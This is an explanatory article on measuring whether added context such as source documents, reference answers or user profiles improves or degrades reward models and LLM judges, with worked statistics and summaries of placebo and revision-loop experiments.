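# When extra context makes reward models and LLM judges worse

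## What reward models and LLM judges read, and why more should not hurt

Reward models and LLM judges, together called learned evaluators, are trained models that score or compare the outputs of AI systems. Where human graders would be too slow or too costly, developers use learned evaluators to supply the reward signal for training language models, rank models on benchmarks, filter training data and monitor AI agents. An evaluator may read only a user's request and a response. Anything else it reads is added context, such as a source document, a known correct answer or a record of the user's tastes. Added context sometimes makes the verdicts worse, although more information should improve them and decision theory contains a proof of roughly that claim.

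### Two kinds of learned evaluator

A scalar reward model maps a prompt and a response to one number. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually build one. They feed the prompt and response as a single string to a pretrained language model, then use a linear projection to turn the last layer's internal representation into a score. They train the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected.

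An LLM judge is a language model that writes its verdict as text, with or without reasons. The verdict can be a grade for one response, a choice between two, or a ranking of many. A judge whose verdicts are used in training is usually called a generative reward model.

Neither kind is always better. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models of both kinds, including two with the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone. On RewardBench, a widely used test of preference judgments, the scalar model scored 93.7 and the judge that reasons before it decides scored 91.9. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences in content, the judge scored higher, at 88.2 against 82.6. Wang and colleagues trained one model of each kind on the same preference data and found that the generative one was clearly better at ranking responses, but most of that advantage disappeared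 when they used the two models as rewards in training.

An evaluator's errors spread furthest during training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model under training produces several responses to each prompt, the evaluator scores them, and the update favours responses that score above the group's average. The evaluator may read very little when it scores them. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the judge reads the question, the response and a single grading criterion, then answers yes, part or no, and a weighted sum of those answers becomes the reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes a drawback of such schemes, which is that they depend strongly on the quality of the judge.

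The same judge can also be used for both training and evaluation. *MatrixReward* (2026) used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to reward an 8-billion-parameter model during training and then to grade the result on four benchmarks. If such a judge mishandles part of its input, the benchmark may well miss the problem because the grader has the same fault. For monitoring, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists judges that follow an autonomous agent's actions and check them against the desired behaviour.

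### Where context enters the score

Most scalar reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. With added context it reads:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | q, c) = σ( r(q, c, y₁) − r(q, c, y₂) )

Here q is the user's request, c is the added context, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r is the evaluator's scoring function. The sigmoid σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts r so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the preference data. The textbook version of the formula omits c. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, include c because a prompt only partly specifies what the user intends, and context narrows the intention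 down.

In a comparison of two responses, only the gap between their scores matters, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. Context that raises or lowers both scores equally therefore does not change the comparison, and context helps or hurts only by moving one score relative to the other. But if a developer compares single scores with a fixed threshold, for example to filter data, a uniform shift changes which items pass.

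For LLM judges the literature uses a looser notation. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the verdict as J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation and C is everything else in the prompt. In practice C can hold quite different things:

| Added context | Example |
|---|---|
| Source material: documents or instructions the response had to respect | The news article behind a summary |
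| Retrieved documents | Search results about a drug dose that the response recommends |
| Reference answer: a known acceptable answer | The worked solution to a mathematics problem |
| Rubric: a written list of criteria | "Cites at least two studies; names one limitation" |
| User profile: a record or summary of past messages and preferences | "Nurse, prefers short answers without jargon" |
| Conversation history | The ten messages before the request |
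| Demonstrations | Two essays with the grades they earned |
| Action log | The commands an AI agent ran and their output |
| Opinions and stakes | A note that another grader gave the response 8 out of 10 |

### Good's argument that free information cannot hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published "On the Principle of Total Evidence" in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's proof and its forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

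Good considered someone who must choose among several acts and can first make an observation at no cost. This person picks whatever has the highest expected value and updates beliefs by the rules of probability. For an evaluator the acts are verdicts v, and the observation is the content e of the added context. Write EU(v) for the expected value of a verdict before reading and EU(v | e) for its expected value after reading e. Good's inequality is then:

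Σₑ P(e) · maxᵥ EU(v | e) ≥ maxᵥ EU(v)

The left side is the average result of reading the context and then choosing the best verdict for what it contains, and the right side is the result of choosing without reading. Reading can't do worse on average, because someone who reads can still choose the same verdict they would have chosen without reading, whatever the context contains. Reading is strictly better whenever no single verdict is best for every possible content.

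Suppose a judge must pick the better of two responses, A and B, and A is better in 60% of such cases. Without further information, the judge picks A and is right 60% of the time. Then add a fact-checking note that favours A in half the cases and B in the other half. A is better in 90% of the cases where the note favours A, and B is better in 70% of the cases where it favours B. A judge that follows the note is right in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 80% of cases.

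If the note is instead nearly worthless, A might be better 65% of the time when the note favours A and 55% when it favours B. The judge should then pick A regardless, and its accuracy stays at 60%. A judge that always picks whichever one the note favours is right in only 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 55% of cases, losing five points entirely because of how it used the note.

*Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, cites earlier work on agents who are harmed by information because they take signals at face value, forget things, think wishfully or are obstinate. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) states more generally that an agent who does worse with a more informative source cannot be a Bayesian maximiser of expected utility.

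Good's result holds in expectation, so a note can still mislead an evaluator in a single case, and a small test can show a drop by chance. The expectation also uses the agent's own probabilities. If those are badly wrong, even faultless updating can lower measured accuracy. An argument in Hosiasson's 1931 paper suits measurement better. She assumed that the agent's probabilities equal the actual frequencies of events, and showed that more evidence then never reduces the gains the agent actually collects. Here, an ideal evaluator means one that has such probabilities and updates them correctly.

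Good's theorem also requires that the choice not alter the facts it depends on. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee fails in strategic settings for this reason. An evaluator that grades a fixed set of responses meets this condition, but one that supplies training rewards may not, because its verdicts shape the responses it grades next. In that case, the theorem does not guarantee that giving the evaluator extra context will improve the trained model.

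If extra context lowers accuracy on a fixed test and the drop isn't due to chance, the evaluator may be handling the context badly, for example by starting with a wrong estimate of its reliability. Otherwise, the context changed the correct verdict but the test's labels stayed the same.

### Context that informs a verdict and context that changes it

Some context is evidence about a question whose answer is already fixed. In an example from *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), a text describes a Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a source that defines it as an infinite one. The citation fails whether or not the judge opens the source, but opening it lets the judge find out. According to You et al., a judge without such evidence has to rely on what it learned in training to decide whether a dosage matches current prescribing information or whether a code change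 works. It may then penalise a valid approach because the approach is new to it.

Other context changes which response is better. Pitis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it should hold under all conceivable circumstances and "non-basic" otherwise. Many preference judgments are non-basic. In one of their examples, a user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The first is better if the user is a student in a nutrition class, and the second is better if the user is preparing for a business competition. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to build a dataset of over 20,000 paired items with such reversals. Without context, every evaluator they tried was right between 49% and 52% of the time, which is about chance, as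 the design guarantees. With a one-sentence criterion, the same evaluators were right between 68% and 98.5% of the time. The highest score came from a model they had trained on this kind of data.

Leaving such context out does not make an evaluator neutral. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's feedback but never reaches the model that learns from it. In its hypothetical example, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot are well off, and most prefer answers that do not mention the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Training therefore steers the chatbot away from mentioning the grant to anyone, including the students who need it. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training under hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a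 response wins against the alternatives. The Borda count reflects how often people prefer a response, but not how much the choice matters to them. More data of the same kind would not help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

Pitis and colleagues also derived a bound that shows when supplying context helps. An evaluator given only the bare prompt in effect assumes some context. Its error is at most the sum of two quantities: the error it would make if given the true context, and the difference between its judgments under the true and assumed contexts. Supplying the true context removes the second quantity but not the first. If the first is larger than the evaluator's error on the bare prompt, the evaluator does better without the context.

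A test can mark an evaluator wrong for using context that the annotators never saw. Suppose annotators chose the nutrition essay without knowing who had asked for it. If the evaluator then receives a profile of the business student and picks the economics essay, the test counts the correct choice as an error. This is less likely with a source document, because showing the document does not change which claims it supports, though it may reveal labels that were wrong from the start.

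### Three suspected causes of real harm

Distraction means that irrelevant or weakly relevant material changes the verdict. For instance, a judge that reads another grader's opinion may agree with it regardless of the response's quality.

Train-test mismatch is a difference between the inputs an evaluator was trained on and those it receives in use. For a scalar reward model trained on bare prompts and responses, a pasted user profile is a new kind of input, and Wu and colleagues note that such models lose accuracy especially on unfamiliar data.

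The length hypothesis is that accuracy falls as the input grows, even when all of it is relevant. The sentence that should decide the verdict would then affect it less than it would in a short prompt.

A long chat history can bring all three at once, so a bare drop in accuracy does not identify the cause.

### Measures of accuracy

The standard measure for comparisons is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the evaluator prefers the response labelled better. Guessing at random gives 50% on average.

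Measuring how well an evaluator finds errors takes more than one metric. Recall is the share of errors that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of correct items left unflagged, so an evaluator that flags everything scores 0.5, the same as chance.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) shows why recall alone is misleading. Without the underlying article, a judge checking sentences flagged 80% of the correct ones and had a balanced accuracy of 0.565. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct ones, and balanced accuracy rose to 0.769. These figures imply that recall fell from about 93% to about 85%. The judge had stopped flagging nearly everything, but someone who tracked only recall would have concluded that the article did harm. An earlier run on the same sentences, with a slightly different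 scoring method, gave balanced accuracies of 0.59 and 0.79, so a change of 0.02 in this set-up means little.

Studies also commonly report F1 and Cohen's kappa. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that really are errors. Some studies compute F1 for the items that pass instead, which can give a very different figure when most items are correct. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If a judge and a human each pass 90% of items, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 90% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

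## How to test whether added context helps or hurts

To test added context, a builder runs the evaluator on the same items with and without it, then compares the verdicts item by item to see whether accuracy changed. A few extra runs show whether the change is noise and, if not, whether it came from the context's content, its length or its mere presence.

### Fix the items and the labels

The test items should resemble the evaluator's real work, and their labels must still be correct once the context is in the prompt. If the context can change which response is better, as a user profile can, annotators must read it before labeling. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) recommends including responses from several models, because a judge may handle one model's output differently from another's. The set also needs responses without errors, because a judge can score better on a set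 of only faulty responses just by flagging more of everything.

The builder should also decide how large a change would matter before seeing the result, because it is hard to choose that number honestly afterward.

### Change one thing

Everything except the added context has to stay the same, including the instructions, output format, model version and sampling settings. When the evaluator compares two responses, the test should run each version of the prompt with the responses in both orders, because many judges favour one position over the other.

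*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports one comparison that meets this standard and one that doesn't. MARO is a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports, and its last stage writes a record of how well the sources support the answer. An LLM judge graded 100 identical answers on a scale from 0 to 2, with and without that record in its prompt. It gave 95 of them the same score both times and scored the other five higher with the record. If the record made no difference, five changed scores would all move in the same direction one time in sixteen, so this is only weak evidence of an effect.

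The second comparison removed the record from the judge's input, changed the source material and moved the judge to a different server, all at once. In the first run, MARO's average fell from 1.530 to 1.370, while a simpler system's fell only from 1.380 to 1.370. Khoeurn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the fall to the record.

### Add a placebo and a filler of the same length

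If accuracy drops, a test with only two versions of the prompt cannot explain why. Two more versions, or arms, narrow the causes down:

| Arm | What the evaluator reads besides the request and response | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | Nothing | The baseline |
| True context | The item's own context | Against bare: the net effect |
| Placebo | Context of the same kind and length from another item | Against true context: the value of having the right content |
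| Filler | Text of the same length, plainly unrelated to the task | Against bare: the effect of length and layout. Against placebo: the effect of wrong material that looks like evidence |

If the filler lowers accuracy as much as the true context does, length or layout is enough to explain the loss. Testing a single line of filler in the same place then helps to tell which, because it changes the layout but adds little length.

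Placebo context can itself affect accuracy. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) studied a related task, in which a model reads several candidate solutions to a problem and writes a final answer. Prompts with the candidates were about 18,700 tokens long, and accuracy was lower than when the model solved the problem from scratch. The researchers then replaced the candidates with solutions to other problems, matched by word count, and excluded any whose answer happened to be right for the original problem.

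Much of the loss remained, and accuracy with the real candidates did not differ detectably from accuracy with the placebo. In the placebo arm, 104 of the 192 wrong answers matched an answer from one of the unrelated solutions, so the model may have been copying. The paper therefore leaves unresolved how much of the loss came from the added length. A filler arm with no answers to copy would have helped separate the effect of length from copying.

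### Repeat every arm

LLM judges change some verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero, a setting meant to minimise randomness. Rerunning the same setup changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts, while the overall score moved by about one point on a 100-point scale. The score moved so little because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

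A builder who sees verdicts change on a fifth of items after adding context may therefore be looking at nothing but noise. Yorke corrects for this by subtracting the average rerun rate of the two setups:

excess change = (share of items that differ between the setups) − (average share that differ when each setup is rerun)

Instructions that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes relative to the default. Rerunning each of the two setups without changes altered 21.2% and 19.3% of outcomes, so the instructions changed 6.7 points more than the average rerun. Rerun rates across the eight setups ranged from 2.0% to 21.2%, so repeating only the bare arm isn't enough. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) makes a similar correction using three identical runs per item, with a 5% excess set in advance as the threshold for practical importance.

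An LLM judge's verdicts vary between identical runs mostly on close calls. In a pilot reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same 50 comparisons ten times at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 of them. On the other ten, any given pair of runs gave different verdicts about a third of the time.

Taking the majority of repeated verdicts makes the result more stable, but the gains shrink quickly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single verdict matched the majority of 50 verdicts 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took about three verdicts, and reaching 95% took 11. Repeating runs doesn't correct a verdict that is consistently wrong.

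### Count the gains and the losses

Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 pairs of responses. Without the context it is right on 700, and with the context it is right on 650. Item by item, the results look like this:

| | Right with context | Wrong with context |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without context** | 610 | 90 |
| **Wrong without context** | 40 | 260 |

The context gained 40 pairs and lost 90. The other 870 pairs came out the same either way and carry no information about which arm is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, therefore uses only the 130 disagreements. If the context made no difference to accuracy, each disagreement would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin, and the expected split would be 65 to 65. *LLMAdBench* (2026) gives the usual form of the test:

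χ² = (|gained − lost| − 1)² / (gained + lost) = (|40 − 90| − 1)² / 130 ≈ 18.5

The 1 corrects slightly for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 18.5 or more about twice in 100,000. The context did harm, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss is 2.8 to 7.2 percentage points.

If the context had instead gained 60 pairs and lost 70, accuracy would have fallen from 70% to 69%, and the formula would give 81 / 130, or about 0.6. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than 40% of the time, so the result is not good evidence that the context hurts. It doesn't show that the context is harmless either, because the interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.2.

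To argue that the added context is harmless, the builder needs the tolerance chosen at the start, which is the largest change they decided to ignore. Khoeurn and colleagues use a standard method that counts two systems as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies wholly inside the tolerance. Here that interval runs from −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the builder could call the two prompts equivalent with a tolerance of 3 points but not with 2.

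Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. If someone treated the 700 and the 650 as results from separate sets of items, the probability of so large a gap by chance would be about 1.7%, roughly a thousand times the paired figure. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items.

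The same paper gives the smallest difference that a paired test can reliably detect:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × σ / √N

N is the number of items and σ is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences. For right-or-wrong verdicts, σ is close to the square root of the share of items on which the arms disagree. The 2.8 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the arms disagree on 13% of items, 1,000 items are enough to detect a change of about 3.2 points, and 200 items a change of about 7. Detecting a one-point change would take about 10,200 items.

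Rerun noise adds gains and losses in equal numbers on average, so it does not bias McNemar's test, but the extra disagreements make small effects harder to detect. Averaging over runs reduces this noise. Khoeurn and colleagues average each question's difference over its runs, then average over questions, and compute the confidence interval by resampling whole questions. Treating five runs of 1,000 items as 5,000 independent items would make the result look much more certain than it is. Sentences from the same response are not independent either, so they need the same care.

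The formula is unreliable when there are few disagreements, so *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 25. If a builder tests five useless additions, each at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is up to about a 23% chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. *LLMAdBench* corrects for this with Holm's procedure, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

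### Check the outputs before counting them

A program usually extracts the verdict from the judge's text, and sometimes fails. If every failure is counted as a wrong verdict, a formatting problem looks like bad judgment. Suppose 50 of the 90 losses in the worked example were replies that the program could not read. Among the readable replies, the judge gained 40 pairs and lost 40 when given the context, so there is no sign that the context made its judgments worse. Without retries, those 50 pairs would still be lost in practice, but the fix would be a better output format rather than different context.

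Unreadable replies can push a judge's score below chance if they count as wrong. A judge that gives a readable verdict on 70% of pairs, and is right on 70% of those, scores 49%. Evaluators need to rule out unreadable replies before looking for other explanations of a below-chance score on long inputs.

Another default hides the problem by recording a failed extraction as "no preference", so context that breaks the output format makes the judge look undecided. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) used this rule in its benchmark runs and reports how often extraction failed for each judge.

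Failure rates also depend on the prompt, so they may differ between the arms. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), a large Qwen3 judge produced readable output in most settings but often failed when it had to reason step by step in Greek. Some judges in that study also returned correctly formatted replies with empty fields. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) sensibly excluded failures only after finding that they made up less than 3% of each judge's replies and that each type was about equally common with original and altered inputs.

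When failures are more frequent, the builder can score them all as right, then all as wrong, and check whether the conclusion changes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) did something similar with 52,500 judgments, of which 5.8% were unreadable. Counting those as positive, counting them as negative or dropping them changed the error rate by less than 0.02 for five of the seven models and by at most 0.061 for the other two. The smallest model's output was unreadable 23% of the time, so an average failure rate across judges can hide one that fails often.

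The worst bugs produce readable verdicts that are wrong. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a program searched each reply for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program counted every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT", and a small model appeared to answer every trivia question correctly. The researchers noticed because they had read some of the wrong answers. They advise checking the distribution of verdicts for impossible values before trusting any verdict.

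### Report recall and false alarms separately

A judge that answers "error" every time has perfect recall, and if 90% of the test items contain errors, its accuracy is 90%. F1 can also be misleading. On a set where half the items contain errors, this judge has an F1 of 0.67, while a more useful judge that catches 55% of the errors and wrongly flags 15% of the correct items has an F1 of 0.65. Balanced accuracy ranks them correctly, at 0.50 and 0.70.

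Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for this reason. They derive it from Youden's J, which is recall minus the false alarm rate and equals zero for a judge that guesses. If two models' true error rates differ by 10 points, a judge with a J of 0.6 will measure a difference of 6 points on average, and a judge that always answers "error" will measure no difference.

In one of their examples, 8.3% of items violate a safety policy. One judge catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the acceptable items. Another catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) because most items are acceptable, but the first has a higher J (0.61 against 0.49). The same reversal can occur between two arms of a context test.

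A single summary number still doesn't show which kind of error changed, and the two kinds are rarely equally harmful. Someone building a monitor needs to know both how often it misses dangerous actions and how often it interrupts harmless ones. For comparisons between two responses, plain accuracy is enough if the better response comes first half the time, because a judge that always picks the first response then scores 50%.

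### A placebo experiment with real errors

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) applies much of this procedure to seven public datasets. In its main experiments, the same judge evaluates each output with and without the source material that the output had to respect, using prompts that are otherwise identical. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evaluates each item three times. When it writes free-text complaints, a complaint from any of the three evaluations counts, which raises recall and false alarms both with and without the source.

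The placebo experiment used RAGTruth, a collection of answers by AI systems that had retrieved documents to work from. Human annotators had marked the errors in those answers. The test covered 250 answers with errors and 50 without. In the placebo arm, the judge received another item's source, from the same type of task and of similar length:

| What the judge saw | Recall | False positives per error-free answer |
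|---|---|---|
| No source | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| Another item's source | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| The true source | 0.923 | 7.5 |

If we look only at recall, the wrong document helped, adding about 15 points, nearly half of the 32 points the true source added. But the wrong document held no information about the errors in the answer. The judge flagged much more of the text, and some of the extra flags happened to fall on real errors. We can see this in the false positives, which rose by 69% with the wrong document and fell with the true source.

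The judge's behaviour makes some sense, because its instructions presented the document as the source and the document didn't support most of the answer. A better judge would have recognised that the document was about something else. When a retrieval system fetches the wrong document, a judge can flag correct answers while the judge's recall appears to improve.

The false-positive comparison is inexact because the 12.4 figure comes from an earlier run on 100 error-free answers, while the placebo arm covered only 50. The experiment also had no arm with unrelated filler, so it can't show how much of the change came from prompt length.

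Another weakness is that every result based on free-text complaints relies on a second, smaller language model, which decided whether each complaint pointed at an error that the annotators had marked. By this method, recall on a larger RAGTruth sample rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. A stricter rule, based on overlap between quoted passages, gave 95% without the source and 92% with it. The choice of method therefore determines whether the source appears to help or hurt recall. The first method is probably more accurate, because the stricter rule gives credit for quoting the faulty text even if the complaint is about something else. Kumar and colleagues later paired complaints with errors from unrelated items, and the matching model accepted only 3 of 598 pairs, but no person checked its decisions.

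All three authors work for a company called Hosho, and they designed one of the evaluators in the study. Before the relevant runs, they wrote down 37 predictions, divided into 83 testable clauses. They stored the predictions in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers cannot confirm the dates. The reported results are at least not flattering. Of the 83 clauses, 32 met their stated thresholds, and 50 of the 81 they tested went in the predicted direction. The placebo prediction was among the failures. They had expected the wrong source to raise false alarms and change recall by no more than three points.

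## Source documents, retrieved passages and reference answers

An evaluator often has to judge whether an output is faithful to other text, such as the article being summarised or the passages a system retrieved before answering. Of all the possible additions to an evaluator's prompt, the case is clearest for this source material. Many test sets already include a reference answer, which makes it a tempting substitute for the source, but on news summaries, adding a correct reference alongside the source cancelled most of the improvement the source had brought.

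### What the source adds

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the study with the placebo experiment, measured how much source documents help judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven fact-checking datasets. People had labelled each claim according to whether a document supports it. Three judges assessed every claim with and without that document. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document, not far above chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

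Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, improved on all eleven datasets. It wrongly rejected 43% of the supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.575 to 0.795, which implies that recall also rose, from about 58% to about 74%. It was therefore not just flagging more claims, as the judge with the placebo document was.

A stronger judge did not make up for a missing document. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it scored 0.587 without the document, far below Gemini's 0.795 with it. On 300 answers from RAGTruth, Opus had a clear lead over Gemini only when both judges had the source. F1, based on the overlap between the text a judge quoted and the marked errors, rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Gemini and from 0.22 to 0.48 for Opus when the source was included.

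In an example from RAGTruth, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that read only this answer found no fault with it in three runs, which is understandable, since a careful system should usually decline to guess. With the passages in its prompt, the same judge flagged the answer because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

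Suppose instead that the three passages had not mentioned cost. The answer could have been the same word for word, and it would have been right. A judge that reads only the answer must treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Kumar and colleagues turn this into a general condition, adapted from a 1970 theorem by the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby. Write w for the source, y for the output and a(y, w) for whether the output is acceptable given that source. If the judge sees only some part or version of the source, h(w), it can be right in every case only if:

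h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every output y

In words, two sources that look the same to the judge must never require different verdicts. Omitting the source violates this condition, but an excerpt can meet it if it keeps everything that could change the verdict. The condition covers only what a perfect judge could do with its input. A real judge can also guess from what it learned in training, which is presumably why the scores without a document were above 0.5.

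Examining the answer more closely does not help with such errors. Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a tool that looks for contradictions between an answer's statements. The judge then raised fewer false alarms, but its recall on 400 RAGTruth answers with errors fell from 0.648 to 0.299, because the faulty answers were internally consistent even though they contradicted their sources.

The source does not always help this much. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct outputs with hallucinated ones, the source material raised Gemini's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852. Accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, and chance could explain both of these smaller gains. In translation from English into German and into Russian, recall fell by 7 and 11 points, respectively, when the judge saw the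 English sentence. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the English drew the judge's attention to the translation's meaning and away from other errors.

They also sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for the error lies. The source lowered recall by 10 points on average when the evidence was entirely in the output, as with a grammatical mistake, and raised it by 21 points when the evidence was entirely outside the output. The translation results account for part of that pattern. These figures measure only recall, so the losses do not prove that the source made the judge worse overall.

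### Acting on the complaints of an uninformed judge

A judge that misses errors is of limited use, but a judge can do damage when another system acts on its complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. A judge listed the faults in each response, the model that wrote the response revised it, and the program counted how many requirements the revision met.

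When a model revised 300 responses over three rounds using complaints from a judge that had not seen the instruction, the share of requirements met fell from 0.851 to 0.731, then 0.706, then 0.683. When the judge did see the instruction, the share rose to about 0.93. The share reached 0.899 when the model was told to revise without receiving any complaints, so using the uninformed judge was worse than using no judge.

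In a single round on all 1,080 responses, the models fixed 90 requirements they had missed and broke 331 they had met when they revised in response to the uninformed judge's complaints. With only an instruction to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, and the other 146 were broken by edits aimed at something else.

This is an extreme test, since few people would grade instruction following without the instruction. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording, as if those were in a system prompt it never received. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points after one round, and two repeats gave nearly the same figure. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and the whole instruction hidden, the share fell by 9 points.

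The same experiment gave less clear results on two other tasks, GSM8K and HaluEval. In GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the source is the problem statement. On HaluEval, the judge without the source still received the question.

| After one round of revision | IFEval: requirements met | HaluEval QA: answers correct | GSM8K: solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
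| Complaints from a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Complaints from a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No complaints, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On HaluEval, the uninformed judge did about as much harm as a bare instruction to revise. On GSM8K, the bare instruction was by far the worst option, and the model turned 69 of 265 correct solutions into incorrect ones. Gemini made the GSM8K solutions slightly worse even when it saw the problem, because most of its complaints about arithmetic were wrong. Haiku, given the same material, improved all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points. A system that revises its work automatically therefore needs a judge that sees the source and makes mostly correct complaints. Its builder should also compare the revision loop with one that sends no complaints.

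### A correct reference beside the article

FRANK contains machine-written news summaries in which annotators labelled each sentence as faithful to the article or not. Every article also comes with a summary written by a person. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini to check 632 sentences, about half of them faulty, under four conditions:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
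|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference alone was no better than no extra context. Adding it to the article raised recall by 9 points and false alarms by 39, and erased about three quarters of the article's gain in balanced accuracy. Two further runs gave 0.619 and 0.627 for the last row, so run-to-run noise does not explain the drop.

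The most likely reason is that a reference summary leaves out some of what the source says. For example, an article might report that a flood closed a bridge and forced forty families from their homes. If the reference mentions only the families and the summary under review mentions only the bridge, a judge that compares the two will find no support for the sentence about the bridge and flag it, even though it is true.

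The reference is useless alone because it fails the condition that two sources which look alike must never call for different verdicts. Two articles, one that mentions a closed bridge and one that doesn't, could have the same reference summary. This does not explain why the reference hurts when the judge also has the article, since the judge could have ignored the reference and still scored 0.769.

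Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge makes the easier comparison. A short reference summary has the same form as the sentence being checked, whereas checking the sentence against an article requires first finding the relevant passage, which may not exist. Their interpretation fits the results, since the judge given both texts behaved more like the judge given only the reference than the judge given only the article.

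The result comes from one dataset and one judge, and it relies on the same model-based matching of complaints to errors as the placebo result. The prompts differed only in the added material, so the experiment did not test whether a plain instruction, such as "the reference is one of many acceptable summaries, so use it only to judge style", would have prevented the damage. A builder who must keep a reference in the prompt could easily test this.

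### When a reference helps

On the question-answering part of HaluEval, where each question has one correct answer, a reference did the opposite. Gemini judged 500 pairs of correct and hallucinated answers:

| What the judge saw | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | about 78% | 20% | 0.790 |
| The question and the answer | 83% | 54% | 0.645 |
| The question, the answer and the source material | 85% | 15% | 0.852 |
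| The question, the answer and the reference answer | 88% | 4% | 0.919 |

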